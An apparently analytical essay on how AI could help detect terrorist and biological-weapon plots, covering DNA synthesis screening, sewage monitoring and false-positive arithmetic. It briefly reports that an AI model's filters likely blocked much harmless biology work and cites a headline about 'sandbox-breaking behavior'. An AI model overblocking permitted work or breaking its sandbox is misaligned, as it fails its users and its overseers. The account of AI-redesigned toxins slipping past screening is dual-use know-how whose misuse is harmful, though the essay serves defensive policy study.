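Reading a message, even in a perfect translation, doesn't always reveal what it means or whether its sender is planning an attack. Shortly before he set off for New York, Zazi emailed an al-Qaeda contact that "the marriage is ready", apparently to signal that the attack was imminent. In 2002 a man from Lackawanna, New York, who had gone to Bahrain to get married, wrote home that "the next meal will be very huge". He and his friends had trained at an al-Qaeda camp, and the FBI arrested them, but Dahl recounts that investigators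 found no firm evidence that they were planning an attack.

Linking records brings together information about one person that is held in several places under different spellings. Matching software compares names, birth dates, addresses and phone numbers, and gives more weight to rare matches than to common ones. Analysts then don't have to check one database against another by hand. Before September 11, the CIA knew that two of the hijackers had attended a terrorist meeting in Malaysia and travelled to the United States, but it did not tell the FBI in time. Software could have made the match quickly if someone had let it search both agencies' files, but getting that permission was harder than matching the records.

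The FBI's ranking tool is meant to help when staff have too many tips to give each one enough attention. Strom and colleagues also recommended automatically searching emergency-call databases, because a report normally reaches counterterrorism staff only if an officer recognises it as suspicious. But tips can also be dropped after someone has read them. A year before the Columbine school shooting in 1999, police had a complaint that one of the future killers was boasting online about building bombs. They found a small bomb near his home that matched the description, and an affidavit for a search warrant was written, but the search never took place.

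Software is well suited to tracking unresolved leads like this. It can flag a search that nobody has carried out, or reopen a file when new information arrives. FBI staff read emails that the army officer Nidal Hasan had exchanged with a radical cleric, and decided that a research paper he was writing explained them. He later carried out the 2009 shootings at Fort Hood. An overworked investigator can't keep revisiting every such decision, but a program could test the innocent explanation against each new record.

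It could also combine clues that would not justify an investigation separately. The standard way to do this is Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form is

odds after the clues = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*ₙ.

Each *L* is how many times more likely a clue is if the person is a plotter than if they are innocent. Suppose that one person in a million is a plotter and that each clue is ten times more likely for plotters. Three clues raise the odds to about 1 in 1,000, and it takes six to make guilt as likely as innocence. A sister's detailed account of a plan might be 100,000 times more likely if the plan is real, and by itself would raise the odds to 1 in 10. These figures are invented, but they show why one good tip can be stronger evidence than many suspicious records.

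The formula also assumes that the clues are independent once we know whether the person is a plotter, but they often aren't. An order for laboratory equipment and a question about ventilation may both come from someone's work with chemicals, in which case the second adds little to the first. A crude system that adds points for each would exaggerate the danger. A more capable one could take the shared explanation into account, and might give a lower score to a busy chemist whom the crude system would flag.

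### The faces in Operation Shams II

A police operation in June 2026 shows how much time AI can save with images. Interpol's *Counter-terrorism operation leverages artificial intelligence to identify 126 terrorism suspects* (2026) describes Operation Shams II, in which 28 officers and experts from 11 countries spent five days in Tunis going through pictures and videos that jihadist groups had published. They extracted 108,076 images of faces. AI-written scripts and AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) automated parts of the collection and investigation. The system removed duplicates and checked image quality, which left 6,362 unique, usable faces, about one in 17.

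At 30 seconds an image, looking through the original set once would have taken about 900 hours, or 32 hours for each of the 28 people, which is most of the time they had. Finding the duplicates by eye would have taken even longer, because a set that size contains about 5.8 billion possible pairs. Software avoids this work by grouping faces with similar templates.

The usable images then went to Interpol's facial recognition system. Iraqi officers supplied hundreds more images from an intelligence dataset on terrorism suspects, so dividing 126 by 6,362 would not give a valid success rate. Trained officers and analysts reviewed the AI's results.

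In this operation, the system sorted and matched pictures that the groups had published themselves, and it could name only people whose faces were already on file. It reportedly identified 126 suspects, who were not necessarily all plotters, since a name doesn't show what someone is planning. But investigators can use a name as a starting point, for example to check whether the person has recently crossed a border. The operation is good evidence that AI can get through a backlog in days, but it doesn't show whether AI can find a plot that nobody suspects.

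### A superintelligent investigator

Superintelligence might foil more plots by following up leads that human investigators have wasted. Of the 86 plots that Strom and colleagues studied, 18 went ahead, and they found references to clues that might have prevented seven of those. An investigator who never dropped a lead and always judged it correctly might have stopped all seven, which would have raised the share of plots foiled from 79% to 87%. That could have saved many lives, since the seven include the September 11 attacks, but 87% is far below the 99.9% that might be needed if weapons of mass destruction were easy to obtain.

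A superintelligence might do better than this by recognising clues that nobody else saw. It could work out an unfamiliar chemical method from a list of purchases, or notice that a suspect's account of his work made no scientific sense. It could also identify which further fact would best distinguish a guilty explanation from an innocent one. The laboratory technician's job seemed to explain why he bought equipment and asked about ventilation. The most revealing record might be his employer's payroll, which would show that he had lost that job.

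AI could monitor suspects indefinitely without getting tired or bored. Police can watch only a few people around the clock, and they have to drop a suspect when another seems more urgent. The Lackawanna men went about their normal lives for months while the FBI watched them. An AI system could keep following a case like that without taking investigators off another one, although suspects who had given up on violence might then remain under watch for the rest of their lives.

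The largest gain might come from running many copies of an AI at once. Giving ten hours of investigation to each of the 4,300 tips that the FBI receives a day would take more than 5,000 people working eight hours every day of the year. AI agents could do the desk work, with one checking the caller's story while another traced the equipment, and share what they found immediately. Copies could also pose as extremists in thousands of chat rooms and wait for plotters looking for help. That would extend one of the methods with the best record, but it would also multiply the risk of talking people into crimes they would never have planned. The copies would also share the same blind spots, so agreement among a thousand of them would not amount to a thousand independent opinions.

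Even a thousand copies would still depend on what somebody had recorded, and information theory has an exact version of this limit, called the data processing inequality. Let *X* be whether someone is plotting, *Y* the records about them, and *Z* any conclusion that depends on *X* only through those records. Then

*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*),

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. A superintelligence could come much closer to this limit than a human analyst, but it could not exceed it. If an attacker and an innocent person leave identical records, it has no way to tell them apart until it obtains something new.

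In the study by Strom and colleagues, lone individuals were behind 35 of the 86 plots, and nearly 30% of their plots reached execution, compared with 16% of those by groups. Someone working alone has no accomplice who might turn informant and no need to send messages that the police could intercept. Many lone attackers still boast online or confide in a friend, and AI could help the police act on that. But if someone tells nobody and uses only things already in the house, there may be nothing to find. Others decide to attack only shortly beforehand, so they leave no trail. Two of the seven attackers who might have been stopped were gunmen already under investigation or court supervision, and Strom and colleagues thought both had acted fairly impulsively.

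Dahl concluded that existing files probably don't contain the intelligence needed to stop the next attack. He expected it to come from more aggressive domestic collection, which he acknowledged raises hard questions for a democracy. A superintelligence would raise the same questions, because once it had learned all it could from existing records, it could improve only by collecting more about people no one had reason to suspect.

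## Could AI reveal a biological attack before or just after release?

Unlike a gunman, someone who wants to start an epidemic needs biological material, equipment, somewhere to work and a good deal of skill. Getting the material and equipment usually leaves records with suppliers, and if the attack succeeds, the infections leave traces too. AI could help the authorities notice both kinds of evidence, but it might also give attackers the skill they lack.

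### How much AI helps an attacker

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

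So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although it may have had no effect. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The trial's biggest limitation as a guide to the present is that its models date from mid-2025, and there seems to be no comparable trial with newer ones.

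AI makes more difference to work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. In another test, a leading model answered 43.8% of specialised laboratory troubleshooting questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists working within their own expertise. Correct answers don't give a novice manual skill, but a novice who can ask AI what went wrong after every failure may need less skill to begin with.

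AI companies publish reports called system cards, in which they assess what a model can do and how risky it is. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model that crosses the first, CB-1, could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The second, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having crossed only CB-1, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

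Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. The blogger Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card on an exercise in which teams of experts used the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were. Zvi agrees with the verdict but wants Anthropic to say what result would have changed it. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, has called for independent risk assessments. This is reasonable, since a company has a stake in whether its own product is judged too dangerous.

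OpenAI's evidence is similar. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over the internet in its trial with 100 participants, but that model is now very old. The system card for GPT-6.2 addresses a different worry, that a model might do the work itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much laboratory work the model could do on its own, in simulation, on three harmless organisms. If a model can direct laboratory robots reliably, the clumsiness of the novices in the trial will matter less.

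AI already speeds up planning and analysis, and probably helps experts and organised groups more than complete beginners. No one knows how far it would get a beginner through the laboratory work in late 2026.

### Questions to a chatbot

Suppose a man with a biology degree decides to make a dangerous virus and starts by asking a chatbot for advice. The AI company has his conversations, and its classifiers can check every message its users send. This amounts to mass surveillance, because the messages checked include those of millions of innocent people, most of whom never ask about viruses.

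An AI model can consider the purpose of a whole conversation rather than just search for alarming words. But a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question, so companies also block requests without judging whether the user is dangerous. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's widely available Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, and an older model answers instead. Organisations can apply for access to the less restricted Mythos through a verification programme. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic claims that the safeguards are just as robust. If so, the predecessor probably blocked a lot of harmless work.

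The check has caught people with expertise. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That wording leaves open whether any of them intended to build a weapon. A blocked user can also continue elsewhere, so the decision whether to refer them to the police matters.

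A company can check users' questions only on the models it runs itself. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, other people can run it on their own computers without anyone else seeing their questions. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of leading biological AI tools that found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

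### Orders for synthetic DNA

Suppose the man next orders custom-made DNA. The supplier has his name, his address and the exact sequence he wants. Checking such orders affects only people who buy synthetic DNA, most of whom work in science, and the supplier has to read the sequence anyway to make the DNA.

Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, explains that his company and other DNA suppliers screen orders by comparing each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If one matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many flagged orders will be innocent, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need dangerous sequences too. Chan and colleagues describe SecureDNA, a system that can compare an order with a list of hazards without revealing either one.

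Comparing sequences works less well when an attacker's sequence doesn't resemble a known one. AI design tools can rewrite a protein's sequence to look unfamiliar, and the protein may still do the same thing. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used such tools to redesign harmful proteins on a computer and tested whether screening software would recognise them. Virtually all of the redesigned sequences passed screening in an initial trial on a single toxin, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025). In the full study, thousands of variants got through.

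The researchers worked with suppliers of screening software to correct the fault. The trade publication GlobalSpec reported that the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. That is a large improvement, but its exact size is unclear, because "virtually all" describes one toxin in an early trial and the 97% covers only the sequences that worried the researchers most. The protein variants were also only predictions, and some might not have worked if made.

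The improvement may not last, since design tools keep getting better. In November 2026, the biosecurity non-profit Sentinel Bio warned in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, because of AI agents, many current screening procedures may be inadequate unless suppliers update them again. AI could also improve screening if it can predict what a sequence does instead of only checking what it looks like.

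Besides stopping a delivery, screening may reveal an attacker to the police after one failed attempt, if suppliers report suspicious orders. Sentinel Bio wants suppliers and governments to disclose little enough that an attacker can't easily tell which companies might let an order through, so that he would risk exposure with each attempt.

### Who has to screen

US government guidance on screening dates from 2010 and was voluntary at first. Gammack describes the industry's own scheme as largely an honour system, in which a supplier that skips the checks may win the order. A 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days.

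The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The non-profit NTI summarises its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). Scientists with federal life-sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order above a short minimum length, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, will test the screening software. The rules also cover benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A certified machine must refuse any job that approved software hasn't authorised.

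The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it doesn't bind laboratories, companies or individuals without federal money, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to apply for it. Suppliers might decide to screen all their customers, but the policy doesn't require them to. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the duty to every supplier, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for such a law. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the signatories consider screening one of the least restrictive biosecurity measures.

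American law can't reach every supplier either. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers. That could work for companies with many such customers, but a supplier that sells only in its own country would have little reason to follow. Hopkins also notes parallel efforts in the UK, the European Union and New Zealand.

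### Laboratories and equipment

The man still has to turn the DNA into a virus, and he needs somewhere to do it. Universities, employers, equipment sellers and contract laboratories, which carry out experiments for paying clients, each hold part of the evidence. Checking contract laboratories affects only their clients and staff, who are probably fewer than the people who buy DNA. AI could read a client's project description and flag work that doesn't fit the stated purpose, or a client company that seems to have no other business.

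These checks are less developed than DNA screening. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on contract research organisations, automated laboratories and physical materials such as live pathogens. It also wants better ways to pass warnings to the police, since a laboratory that turns away a suspicious client may currently be the only one that knows about them.

An insider is much harder to catch. Someone who already works in a virology laboratory has passed the staff checks, and their purchases may look just like their colleagues'. Software could compare their orders with their assigned projects, but a colleague may still be more likely to notice that something is wrong, just as people who knew the plotters revealed many of the terrorist plots in Dahl's study.

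### Checking customers or watching everyone

Choke points are useful partly because they raise the base rate, the share of attackers among the people checked. If an attacker must order DNA, the authorities can check only the people who order it. The next table shows the effect for a country with one plotter. It assumes that every check flags the plotter and one in a thousand innocent people. The group sizes are invented.

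| Who is checked | Innocent people checked | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is the plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 300 million | 300,000 | 1 in 300,001 |
| Users of an AI model | 100 million | 100,000 | 1 in 100,001 |
| Buyers of synthetic DNA | 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 101 |
| Clients of contract laboratories | 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 11 |

Police could interview 100 DNA customers in a few weeks, but they could not interview 300,000 people with any care. The false positive rate would probably be higher among DNA customers than in the general population, because more of them have legitimate reasons to work with dangerous organisms. Even if it were 20 times higher, the check would flag only 2,000 people. Checking an order is also less intrusive than putting a camera in someone's home, because the supplier learns little beyond what the customer chose to tell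 it.

Watching the whole population could catch someone who never goes through these checks, for example because he took his material from a workplace or collected it from nature. That is the strongest argument for broader surveillance, but the system would still have to distinguish his work from that of thousands of innocent scientists.

The comparison will change if making a pathogen requires fewer specialised supplies. Sentinel Bio, which has campaigned for DNA screening, accepts that screening could become less robust and says it would then change its priorities. A government that relies on choke points therefore has to keep checking whether attackers still need to go through them.

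Authorities could also combine records from several choke points, but doing this for every customer in advance would recreate mass surveillance on a smaller scale. It would be less intrusive to let investigators request the other records only after one supplier had raised a serious concern.

### Finding the outbreak

If every earlier check fails, the first evidence may come from infected people. AI could search test results and symptom records from doctors and hospital laboratories, and spot an unusual cluster even when each hospital sees only one or two cases. This would involve the records of everyone who seeks treatment. Detection can also be slow, because many people stay at home until they are seriously ill and doctors may at first mistake a new disease for a familiar one.

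Sewage contains traces of pathogens from infected people who never see a doctor. Public health agencies or water companies collect samples that cover everyone connected to the sewer. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage although doctors had reported no cases of paralysis. But they were testing specifically for polio, and a test for one virus won't detect others.

Metagenomic sequencing can find a virus that nobody was looking for, because it isn't limited to one target. Software compares the fragments of genetic material, called reads, with known genomes and sets aside the reads from bacteria, food and familiar viruses. It can then look for a known virus that contains something unexpected, or for an unfamiliar sequence that becomes more common week after week. The second method can work even if no database contains anything similar, because an epidemic grows whatever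 the virus's genome looks like.

The value of finding an outbreak earlier depends on how fast it grows. If the number of people infected doubles every *T* days, detecting the virus when a share *p*₁ of the population has caught it, instead of waiting for a larger share *p*₂, gains

*T* × log₂(*p*₂/*p*₁) days.

If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak when 1 in 1,000 people have been infected, instead of 1 in 100, gains about ten days (3 × log₂(10)). In a city of a million, that is the difference between 1,000 infections and 10,000. Ten days is too short to develop a vaccine, but officials could use the time to warn hospitals, distribute masks and start tracing contacts. Delays quickly reduce this lead. If the laboratory takes a week to collect, sequence and analyse a sample, the outbreak will have grown about fivefold by the time anyone hears of it.

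Detecting a virus in sewage is expensive mainly because very little of the genetic material there comes from the virus. Suppose that when 1 in 100 people has caught it, one sequencing read in ten million is viral, and that analysts need 100 viral reads to be confident. They must then sequence a billion reads. To detect the virus earlier, when 1 in 1,000 people has caught it, they need ten billion. If a billion reads cost $1,000, daily sampling at one site costs $365,000 a year for the later warning and $3.65 million for the earlier one. Getting the warning another ten days earlier would multiply the cost by ten again.

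Those prices and read counts are illustrative. Researchers can measure the viral share for diseases that already circulate by comparing sewage with known infections, but for a new virus they must estimate it from similar ones. Some viruses reach sewage in much smaller amounts than others, and laboratories differ in how well they recover viruses from samples. Better sample preparation could help more than better AI. If it made viral reads ten times as common, it would gain the same ten days without extra sequencing.

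On these assumptions, the earlier warning would cost $3.65 per person a year at a site serving a million people, compared with $140 for Bostrom's freedom tag. The two systems do different jobs, but a country could afford sewage monitoring long before it could afford the tags.

False alarms are a problem here too. If software tracks a million sequences and each has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing to grow steadily by accident, about 100 of them will look like new epidemics. Analysts can reject most of these by checking a second sample or another city. A false alarm from sewage monitoring doesn't get anyone arrested, but people will soon ignore officials who announce too many nonexistent outbreaks.

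Sewage monitoring can detect an outbreak, but it doesn't identify the attacker. It may not even show that there was an attack, since a natural virus or one released in a laboratory accident can spread in the same way. Signs of engineering in the genome would strengthen the suspicion of an attack, and investigators could then search DNA suppliers' records for matching orders. With eight years of records, they might find a customer whose order had seemed harmless at the time. If the attacker used a stolen sample, however, there may be no matching order.

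## How many innocent people would be flagged?

A system that looks for every kind of attacker, not just those who order DNA, has to screen the whole population. Even if the system is very accurate, most of the people it flags will be innocent.

### The arithmetic for a whole country

Suppose a country has 300 million people and 300 of them are planning an attack, a base rate of one in a million. A tool flags 99% of the plotters and 0.1% of everyone else.

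It flags 297 plotters and 0.1% of the other 299,999,700 people, which is about 300,000 innocent people. Its precision is 297 out of roughly 300,300, so about one flag in a thousand is correct.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When plotters are this rare, precision is close to *bs*/*f*. Raising the sensitivity from 99% to 100% would catch three more plotters but hardly change the precision. Cutting the false positive rate, *f*, would raise precision far more. For half of the people flagged to be plotters, *f* has to be about as low as the base rate, here one in a million.

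Published test results can hide this problem because test sets usually contain a far higher share of dangerous cases than real life does. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports on software that looks for mental health crises in text conversations. For violence towards others, the filter caught 99.2% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Of its flags, 93.7% were right, which implies that about 13% of the test conversations involved such violence. With the same error rates in the imaginary country, the filter would flag three million innocent people, and about one flag in 10,000 would be right.

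Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even more misleading. A program that never flagged anybody would be 99.9999% accurate in this country. For this reason, *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) recommends reporting other measures alongside accuracy.

### A second check

Checking the flagged people again with a second tool could remove most of the false positives. If the second tool has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent of the first tool's, it would flag 294 of the 297 plotters but only 300 of the 300,000 innocent people. Precision would rise from one in a thousand to 294 out of 594, or just under half.

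To match that, a single check with 99% sensitivity would need a false positive rate of about one in 990,000, roughly a thousand times lower than the original 0.1%. Even confirming such a rate would be hard. If evaluators ran the tool on three million innocent people without one false alarm, they could be only 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million.

The improvement depends on the two tools making independent errors, so that innocent people flagged by the first tool are no more likely than other innocent people to be flagged by the second. The table shows what happens when they are more likely. In every row, the second check catches 99% of the plotters who reach it.

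| Share of the first check's false flags that the second repeats | Plotters left | Innocent people left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 294 | 300 | 49.5% |
| 1% | 294 | 3,000 | 8.9% |
| 10% | 294 | 30,000 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 294 | 150,000 | 0.2% |

The two checks' errors are unlikely to be independent, because the first check flags the innocent people who most resemble plotters, such as chemists, crime novelists and people who share a name with a suspect. A test of scam detection gives a rough idea of how software treats such lookalikes. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) tested a system on 76 harmless conversations written to resemble common scams, and the system wrongly flagged five of them, or 6.6%. If a second check for plotters did as badly on lookalikes, about 20,000 innocent people would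 remain flagged and precision would be 1.5%.

Using a different AI model for the second check helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The nine made so many of the same mistakes that they were worth only about two independent votes. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. The calculation uses a standard formula,

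effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of models and *φ* the average correlation between two models' errors, here 0.39. However many models one adds, the total can't exceed 1/*φ*, or about 2.6.

If that correlation held for false flags, the second tool would repeat about 39% of the first one's mistakes, and only one flag in 400 would be right. It may not hold, because people often disagree on the questions Kohli used, and the models got about a third of them wrong. But other tests also found shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the prompt did not remove the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that both made mistakes in the same places,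 so using one to check the other helped little.

Better models may still make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. They also make fewer errors overall, so a pair of them may still be the better choice, but multiplying their error rates would understate how often both are wrong.

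A second check is more likely to be independent if it uses new information. An investigator who rings a flagged chemist's employer learns something that neither model had. German police do a simple version of this with airline passenger data. According to Site36's *Passenger data at German police many matches but far fewer hits* (2021), computers produced 111,588 matches with police databases in 2019, and 1,960 remained after staff checked them. Many matches came from similarly spelled names, and the passenger data often had no date of birth to help tell people apart. Checking whether two records belong to the same person is much easier than finding out what that person intends, so the police can't expect to clear suspected plotters as quickly.

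Both sides can also cite true figures about the European Union's passenger screening. The European Commission argued that the system spares honest travellers because only a small fraction of passengers' data reached the police, the law journal eucrim reports. The campaign group EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* cites the Commission's own finding that five in six people the automated analysis flagged were false matches. Likewise, the tool in the imaginary country leaves 99.9% of people unflagged, but nearly all its flags are wrong. The EU's Court of Justice required staff to review the matches, but Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes that the court never said how many false positives would be too many.

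### What the false flags cost

Investigators would have to review the 300,000 flags. *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment* (Acklin, Topping and colleagues, 2025) reports that two trained experts took 2.5 and 3 hours to score one suspect's already prepared file with a standard checklist. If a desk review takes three hours and clears nine people in ten, and the remaining 30,000 each need 40 hours of interviews and other enquiries, the total is 2.1 million hours. That would occupy nearly 1,200 people full-time for a year. Finding each plotter would take about four years of one investigator's work.

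A rich country could afford that. It would mean about 820 flags a day, a fifth of the number of tips the FBI already receives. Jonas and Harper, whose case against data mining is discussed below, think the expense would be impractical, but they assume a false positive rate of 1%, which would make the expense ten times as high.

The calculation assumes that the tool flags 0.1% of innocent people in a year. If it instead made new errors at that rate every day, it would produce 300,000 false flags a day, more than any police force could follow up. Reviewers would also see about a thousand innocent people for every plotter. After clearing hundreds of files in a row, a reviewer may rush the next one and clear a plotter, so the sensitivity of the whole system could be well below 99%.

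For the people flagged, the harm ranges from a records search they never learn about to losing a job after the police call their employer. If one in 100 of the 30,000 full enquiries led to a lost job or a wrongful arrest, this would happen to 300 innocent people a year, about as many as the plotters the system found. Over 50 years, if each year's errors were independent, about one innocent person in 20 would be flagged at least once. In practice the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, so fewer people would be affected, but the harm to each would be much greater. The US National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), written by an expert committee, warns that badly controlled programmes could create second-class citizens who are less free to travel, communicate or practise certain trades.

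Chatham House (2019), a British think tank, argued, by contrast, that accurate prediction could reduce the number of people under invasive monitoring. This is plausible where the police now monitor people on cruder grounds, such as belonging to a mosque or a political group. But the number would fall only if the police stopped using those grounds when they adopted prediction.

### Why fraud is easier to find than terrorism

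The error rates of the tool in the example are assumed. Building such a tool is difficult because software normally has to learn from past cases what a plotter looks like. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) argues that this can't work for terrorism. Jonas was an engineer at IBM, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They object to searching everybody's records for patterns that supposedly predict an attack, but not to following links from a known suspect.

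Banks can train their software on many thousands of known frauds a year, and the frauds tend to resemble each other. Dahl's study found only about seven unsuccessful plots a year against American targets, ranging from lone gunmen to organised bomb plots. Motives vary too. *Extreme overvalued beliefs and identities* describes violent extremists whose ideologies are now so mixed and changeable that officials speak of "salad bar extremism". With so few cases and thousands of possible clues, some clues will fit past attackers by coincidence.

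If there is no reliable pattern, software can look for anything unusual instead. Jonas and Harper argue that everyone is unusual in some way, and that a terrorist can escape such a search by behaving normally.

The National Research Council's committee largely agreed. It added that banks usually find out whether a transaction was fraudulent, and can clear up a false alarm by calling the customer. Counterterrorism agencies rarely learn the truth about the people in their databases, so they can't use past mistakes to improve their software. The committee concluded that automated terrorist identification was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". It was more hopeful about searching for patterns that analysts had defined in advance, because some attacks can be prepared in only a few ways. A search for suspicious DNA orders is one example.

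Jonas and Harper's best example is less one-sided than they suggest. After September 11, the owner of the data company Seisint searched American records for people with traits he associated with terrorists, including their ethnicity and religion. His list had 1,200 names, including five of the 19 hijackers. Jonas and Harper stress that more than 99% of the list was wrong, but one name in 240 was right, which is better than the tool in the imaginary country, and the police could have investigated 1,200 people. The stronger objections are that he already knew what kind of attackers he was looking for, that he missed the other 14 hijackers, and that he treated people as suspects partly because they were Muslims.

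### Can language models judge a threat?

Both works predate modern language models, which weaken the argument that there are too few examples to learn from. A fraud detector has to be trained on many frauds, but a language model has already learned about chemistry, weapons, grievances and threats from a vast range of text. It can recognise a plan from its content, even if nobody has attempted it before, and assess whether an innocent explanation fits.

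Some tests support this. *Ep 59. Can AI and LLMs like ChatGPT assess school shooting threats?* describes Riedman's doctoral research, in which six leading models rated six fictitious threats based on real ones. Their average ratings were within one point of 245 police officers' ratings, and the models disagreed with each other less than the officers did. American schools receive about 100,000 threats a year, so consistent sorting would be useful. But the research compared the models only with the officers' opinions. Because the threats were fictitious, nobody could check whether the ratings predicted shootings.

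Acklin and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o the same file on one man, and the same checklist, as their two experts. The checklist, called TRAP-18, has eight warning behaviours, such as making a direct threat, and ten background characteristics. The model took less than two minutes and agreed with both experts on all eight warning behaviours. Agreement on the background characteristics was lower, both between the model and the experts and between the experts themselves. When the researchers reworded one item, the model also changed its answer on another, marking a history of criminal violence as present when both experts had marked it as absent. The study covered only one case, and newer models may be more consistent.

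Consistency can also hide a bias towards suspicion. *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* compared how experts and models rated invented case histories. The models were more consistent, but they gave higher risk scores and put more weight on a person's past and less on recent improvement. If they scored the public the same way, they would flag more people who had changed. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) warns that models can miss offline context and social nuance, which could lead them to mistake a joke or a song lyric for a threat.

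None of these tests measured how many ordinary people a model would wrongly flag, and studies of past attackers can't supply that figure either. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026) found 13 of the 18 TRAP-18 indicators (72%) in the attacker. To know how useful the indicators are, one would also need to know how many harmless people show that many.

Language models are more promising for assessing threats that someone has already reported than for screening the whole population. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 school threats were serious (an invented figure). A tool with 99% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 99 of them and about 100 harmless ones, so half its flags would be right after a single check. If the same tool screened the whole population, one in a thousand of its flags would be right.

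### What a superintelligence could not know

A superintelligence could avoid many of these mistakes. If someone has already made a plan and left enough evidence of it, a sufficiently capable system might recognise the plan almost every time while flagging very few innocent people. Better inference can remove these errors because whether the person has a plan is already settled.

Even a very capable AI may be unable to tell what a person will decide later. Suppose 3,000 angry people each have a 10% chance of attacking within a year, and nothing about them now shows which ones will. On average, 300 of them will attack. Even if a superintelligence knew each person's probability exactly, it could catch all 300 only by flagging all 3,000, including 2,700 people who would never have attacked. That is far better than 300,000 false flags, but its precision could not exceed 10%. If it flagged only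 people who were more likely than not to attack, it would flag none of the 3,000.

More data might shift some of those probabilities towards 0 or 100%. But a decision can depend on a chance meeting, a job offer or a quarrel that hasn't happened yet, so the system would have to predict these events too. Today's models are a long way from this. *Decoding the Human Factor* (2026) says they are still limited at simulating how particular individuals behave. Even people with a plan may abandon it, as some of the plotters in Dahl's study did.

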